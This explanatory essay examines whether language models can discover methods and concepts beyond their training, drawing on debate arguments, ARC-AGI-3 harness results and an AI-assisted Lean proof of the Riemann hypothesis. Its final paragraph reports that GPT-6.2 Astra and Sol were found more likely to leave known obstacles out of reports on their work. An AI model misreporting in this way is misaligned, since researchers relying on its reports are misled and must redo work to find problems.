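However, models don't learn only from human text, and Demski describes how newer training methods have reduced their dependence on it. Training on text alone limits a model, at best, to what people can produce in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade raises it further, because the model produces its own attempts and nobody has to judge them. A model that reasons at length before answering also discovers some things at run time, so much of the discovery happens in training, but not all of it.

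### Learning how to discover

Training can teach a model a process of discovery, so the weights may contain one even though they contain no history of how training found its solutions.

Suppose a developer trains two models on invented operations like glim. The first memorises the rules for 1,000 named operations. The second is trained to look at a few results from an unknown operation, propose a rule, test it on another case and revise it if the test fails. Neither model can describe how training set its weights. Given a new operation, the first has no rule to apply, while the second may find one. Generalisation here depends on whether training taught the model a general way of finding solutions, which it can have without any memory of its own training.

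Benson-Tilsen anticipates a version of this objection, that the training data might capture the methods behind human intelligence well enough for a model to learn them. He agrees that his case partly depends on whether this is true, but sees no reason to believe it. He argues that evolution found those methods through a very long search that favoured designs that produce minds able to learn well over a lifetime. Researchers have found few comparable ideas, he says, and shouldn't expect a given piece of software to contain the rest by accident.

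Reinforcement learning gives a partial answer, because it can strengthen methods that don't appear in the training text. If checking an answer or trying a simpler case helps a model solve set tasks, training will make the model do it more often. But the model must sometimes produce a useful step by chance before training can reward it, and training on set tasks rewards something much narrower than learning well over a lifetime. Some methods are also hard for a model to carry out in text, as Patel found with long backtracking searches. So neither the missing record nor reinforcement learning is enough to establish whether models have a general method of discovery.

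### Recombination and new concepts

If models could recombine their knowledge freely, they might go a long way without discovering anything else. Demski and others in the debate discussed the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from what people already know. Demski thinks a model that had memorised what people know and could combine it step by step in a chain of thought would answer questions better than any human expert. He also describes an "inductive closure", which adds general rules inferred from known cases, then whatever follows from those rules, and so on.

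Demski doesn't think current models can reach either limit. When he discussed category theory, a branch of mathematics, with a language model, he found no flaw in its explanations of textbook material, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly new way. This looks like the knowing–using gap in a more advanced subject. He suggests the model might have answered too quickly or tried too hard to give him what he asked for. He had not yet repeated the discussion with a model trained to reason before answering.

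Benson-Tilsen thinks recombination wouldn't be enough. He distinguishes copied ideas from "originary" ones, which originate with the person who has them. A child who works out what chairs have in common before learning the word "chair" has an originary concept, even though billions of people had it first. He thinks children learn mostly this way and language models don't. If he is right, a model couldn't solve a problem that requires a concept it lacks, however well it combined the concepts it had.

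Demski replies that current models are a little creative, "rather than zero creative". His main evidence is *Connecting the Dots*, the study in which models stated the definition of a hidden function after seeing only its inputs and outputs. Benson-Tilsen responds that those models merely attached a new label to something they already represented, which he considers the less important part of learning a concept.

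Later experiments partly support Benson-Tilsen's interpretation. Wang and colleagues' experiments with steering vectors suggest that training on a code-named city mainly activates what the model had already learned about Paris. But Atkinson and colleagues' models learned and reported random sets of preferences that matched no familiar concept. Each set combined familiar attributes, such as noise and room size, in a new way, so it lies somewhere between a new label and a new concept. No experiment described so far shows a model forming a concept it couldn't have assembled from ones it already had. It is hard to say what such an experiment would look like, since human concepts may also be assembled from earlier ones.

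The two also disagree about whether this ability will grow. Demski expects it to, because larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data and developers are working to remove particular weaknesses. He also cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Some performed about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen replies that this is much worse than current models, so he doesn't see the point. The result weakens the claim that language models need vastly more text than people to learn language, but it doesn't show that learning from less text makes a model better at forming concepts.

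Even if every step of the argument were true, the region "near the trained types" could still be very large. Demski doubts that automating AI research requires much of the kind of creativity Benson-Tilsen has in mind. Programs could do the routine work, leaving human researchers more time for new ideas. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would speed up research, but doubts that it would do so by much, because important ideas usually come from long effort and don't become ten times as frequent when people have ten times as much spare time.

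### Stored knowledge and on-the-spot problem-solving

Some AI researchers make a more moderate case for the fourth step, using two terms from psychology. Crystallised intelligence consists of knowledge and practised methods, while fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. On this view, current models have a great deal of crystallised intelligence and much less fluid intelligence. People learn to associate the two because everyone has limited time and memory, so someone who knows a lot has usually learned quickly. A model can train for far longer and remember far more than any person, so its knowledge is a poor guide to how well it will handle unfamiliar problems.

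People who hold this view also think models are relatively better at adapting within a single task than at learning efficiently over weeks or months. They don't treat the weakness as permanent. One researcher who holds the view expects AI to fully automate AI research within about five and a half years, with a 25% chance that this happens within two and a half. He expects models to overtake people at everything, including on-the-spot problem-solving, between three months and four years after AI research is fully automated.

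One of several objections to this position in online discussion is that reinforcement learning gives models what amounts to real problem-solving ability, but only on topics that the training covered well. On other topics, according to this objection, the model falls back on the much weaker ability it gained from pretraining. If so, a high score on a new problem might show only that training covered its topic well.

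Another objection is that pretraining supplies the components of intelligence, and reinforcement learning makes them work together reliably. Errors accumulate over many steps, so a small improvement in a general habit, such as checking one's work, could look like a new ability on long tasks.

A third objection is that people expect models to do things unlike anything in their training. A project lasting several days requires a model to learn as it goes, but the tasks it practised were much shorter. Defenders of the original view think that people who had done only eight-hour projects could still complete a year-long one after a difficult start. A critic who had taught philosophy disagreed, because students who had written only short essays struggled with long ones. If the critic is right, people also generalise less well from short tasks to long ones than is assumed when they are compared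 with models.

Some critics also find the forecast circular, because it isn't obvious how models that lack on-the-spot problem-solving could do the research needed to develop it. The forecaster replies that a lot of AI research along current lines would probably produce this ability, and that models could probably do that research without being very good at on-the-spot problem-solving themselves. He also bases part of his forecast on the improvement already visible in models' problem-solving. Another participant adds that AI research today consists largely of listing obvious next steps and trying them, which models should be able to do.

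### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests on-the-spot problem-solving fairly directly. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games.

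When the benchmark was released, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In July, ARC Prize reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves.

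The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material. With those changes, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

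ARC Prize later tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets every company's model carry forward only the notes it writes, which keeps the comparison fair. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. The next table gives Astra's scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
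| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports wrongly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW's own early coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

TNW concludes from the last row of the table that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That is true of the scores, but the harness let the model keep more of what it had already worked out, and didn't supply any solutions. The high score with no reasoning effort is still puzzling, because that setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of long conversations may explain much of the gain there, but ARC Prize didn't report testing each feature separately.

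These results bear mainly on the claim that models lack a process of discovery. Training could not have taught Astra the rules of a game it had never encountered, so it had to discover them by playing. Its notes suggest that it did. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which actions to take next. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even models that solved a game would need many more actions than people, and it acknowledges that Astra didn't.

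In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. The programs turned its discoveries into explicit procedures that it could correct and reuse. The result therefore measures the model and its programs together, whereas the people in ARC Prize's study had no such tools.

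Practice on similar games could explain part of the improvement. Anyone can play 25 of the games online, and a developer could generate many more in the same style. A model trained on thousands of them might learn to test every control first, watch which objects move and look for a pattern that marks the goal. The published results don't show whether OpenAI did this. Further training could explain the large differences between models, but not the improvement from changing GPT-5.6 Sol's harness, because the model was the same.

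There is some evidence that practice on the public games wouldn't be enough. ARC Prize (2026) reports a prize-winning competitor's remark that results on the public games didn't reliably predict results on the leaderboard. The remark was about a smaller model, though, and a developer with more resources could make a wider variety of practice games.

If Astra did practise on similar games, its score would be weaker evidence of transfer to a new type of problem. But it would be good evidence that training can build a method of discovery into a model's weights, even if the method works only on games of this kind, since Astra would still have to find each new game's rules for itself. If Astra didn't practise on similar games, its training did transfer to a new type of problem. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the argument.

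Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, updated in November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Its GPT-6 score matches the Provider Adapter result, but the page doesn't list the harness used for each score, so the scores may not all be comparable.

The same list suggests that a model's score on one test of novelty can be a poor guide to its score on another. ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, tests whether a model can infer a visual rule from a few examples in still images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%. A difference in harness could account for much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, since changing the harness alone raised Astra's score at low effort by about 80 points. Even so, Inkling 2 Small could infer rules from examples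 that someone had chosen for it, but with the harness ARC Prize used, it failed almost completely when it had to find out for itself what to look at.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most research has none of these features.

### Proving an open conjecture

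Open problems in mathematics are a different kind of test because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knows. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with an internal version of Claude.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof a day later, after checking it with several independent programs. They also certified the statement it proves, which matters because a valid proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. The certificate didn't cover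 Alpöge's claim to have also proved a more general version.

How the work was divided is less clear. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge described moving the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that he chose a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Both accounts rely on Alpöge, and the computer check can't confirm them because it shows only that the proof is correct.

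The proof is strong evidence that a model can recombine knowledge to reach results that weren't in its training data. If Alpöge's account is right, the central advance combined two ideas, with the human proposing where to look and the model doing much of the rest. Claude worked under very different conditions from the small models that failed to connect two facts in a single forward pass. It could write out its intermediate results and use them in later steps, and a program could reject faulty ones.

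The proof is weaker evidence about unseen types of problem. Claude had almost certainly practised proving theorems in training, probably in Lean as well. That practice couldn't have given it this proof, but could have taught it many of the techniques the proof uses. The result also doesn't show whether Claude could have chosen the approach without Alpöge. Benson-Tilsen could accept the proof and still ask whether it required a new concept or an extremely long combination of old ones. Mathematicians may be able to answer that once they understand the proof, but James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician quoted by IBTimes Australia, says nobody fully understands it yet.

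Difficulty for people is also a poor measure of novelty for a model. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The same model scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can learn in minutes. The harness partly explains that low score, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings, the model scored only 38.3% on the public games, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

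### The cost of less reliable transfer

If success on a new type of problem is possible but uncertain, a user can often make up for low reliability with repeated attempts. When attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer, the average cost of a solution is

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

Here c is the cost of one attempt, including the check, and p is the probability that it succeeds. Suppose an attempt at a familiar problem costs $0.10 and succeeds 95% of the time, so a solution costs about $0.105 on average. An attempt at an unfamiliar problem might need much more reasoning, cost $2 and succeed 20% of the time, so a solution would cost $10 on average, about 95 times as much. Under the strong conclusion, p would be no higher for a trained model than for random guessing, and no realistic budget would be enough for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

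On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than most people, so it didn't need more experience of a game to learn it. But it cost much more money. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, which would match those rates only if it covered nearly 1,000 games, far more than the benchmark contains. However, most of the payment to people was for their time and willingness to take part, and the price of running a given model tends to fall.

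The formula also assumes that answers can be checked reliably. Lean can check formal proofs, and a game shows when a player has completed a level. Demski complained that when he asked models to prove new theorems, their proofs looked plausible but contained a basic logical error, and that newer models made these errors harder to spot. A formal checker would catch them. Without a reliable check, the user of a model with a 20% success rate may not know which one in five answers is right.

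Open-ended research often lacks such a check, because it takes judgement to decide whether a question was worth asking or an experiment was fair. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI was assessing how much its model could contribute to AI research, a field in which the model has had a lot of relevant training, so the result doesn't measure transfer to new types of problem. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who relies on such a report would have to repeat part of the work to find out what went wrong.
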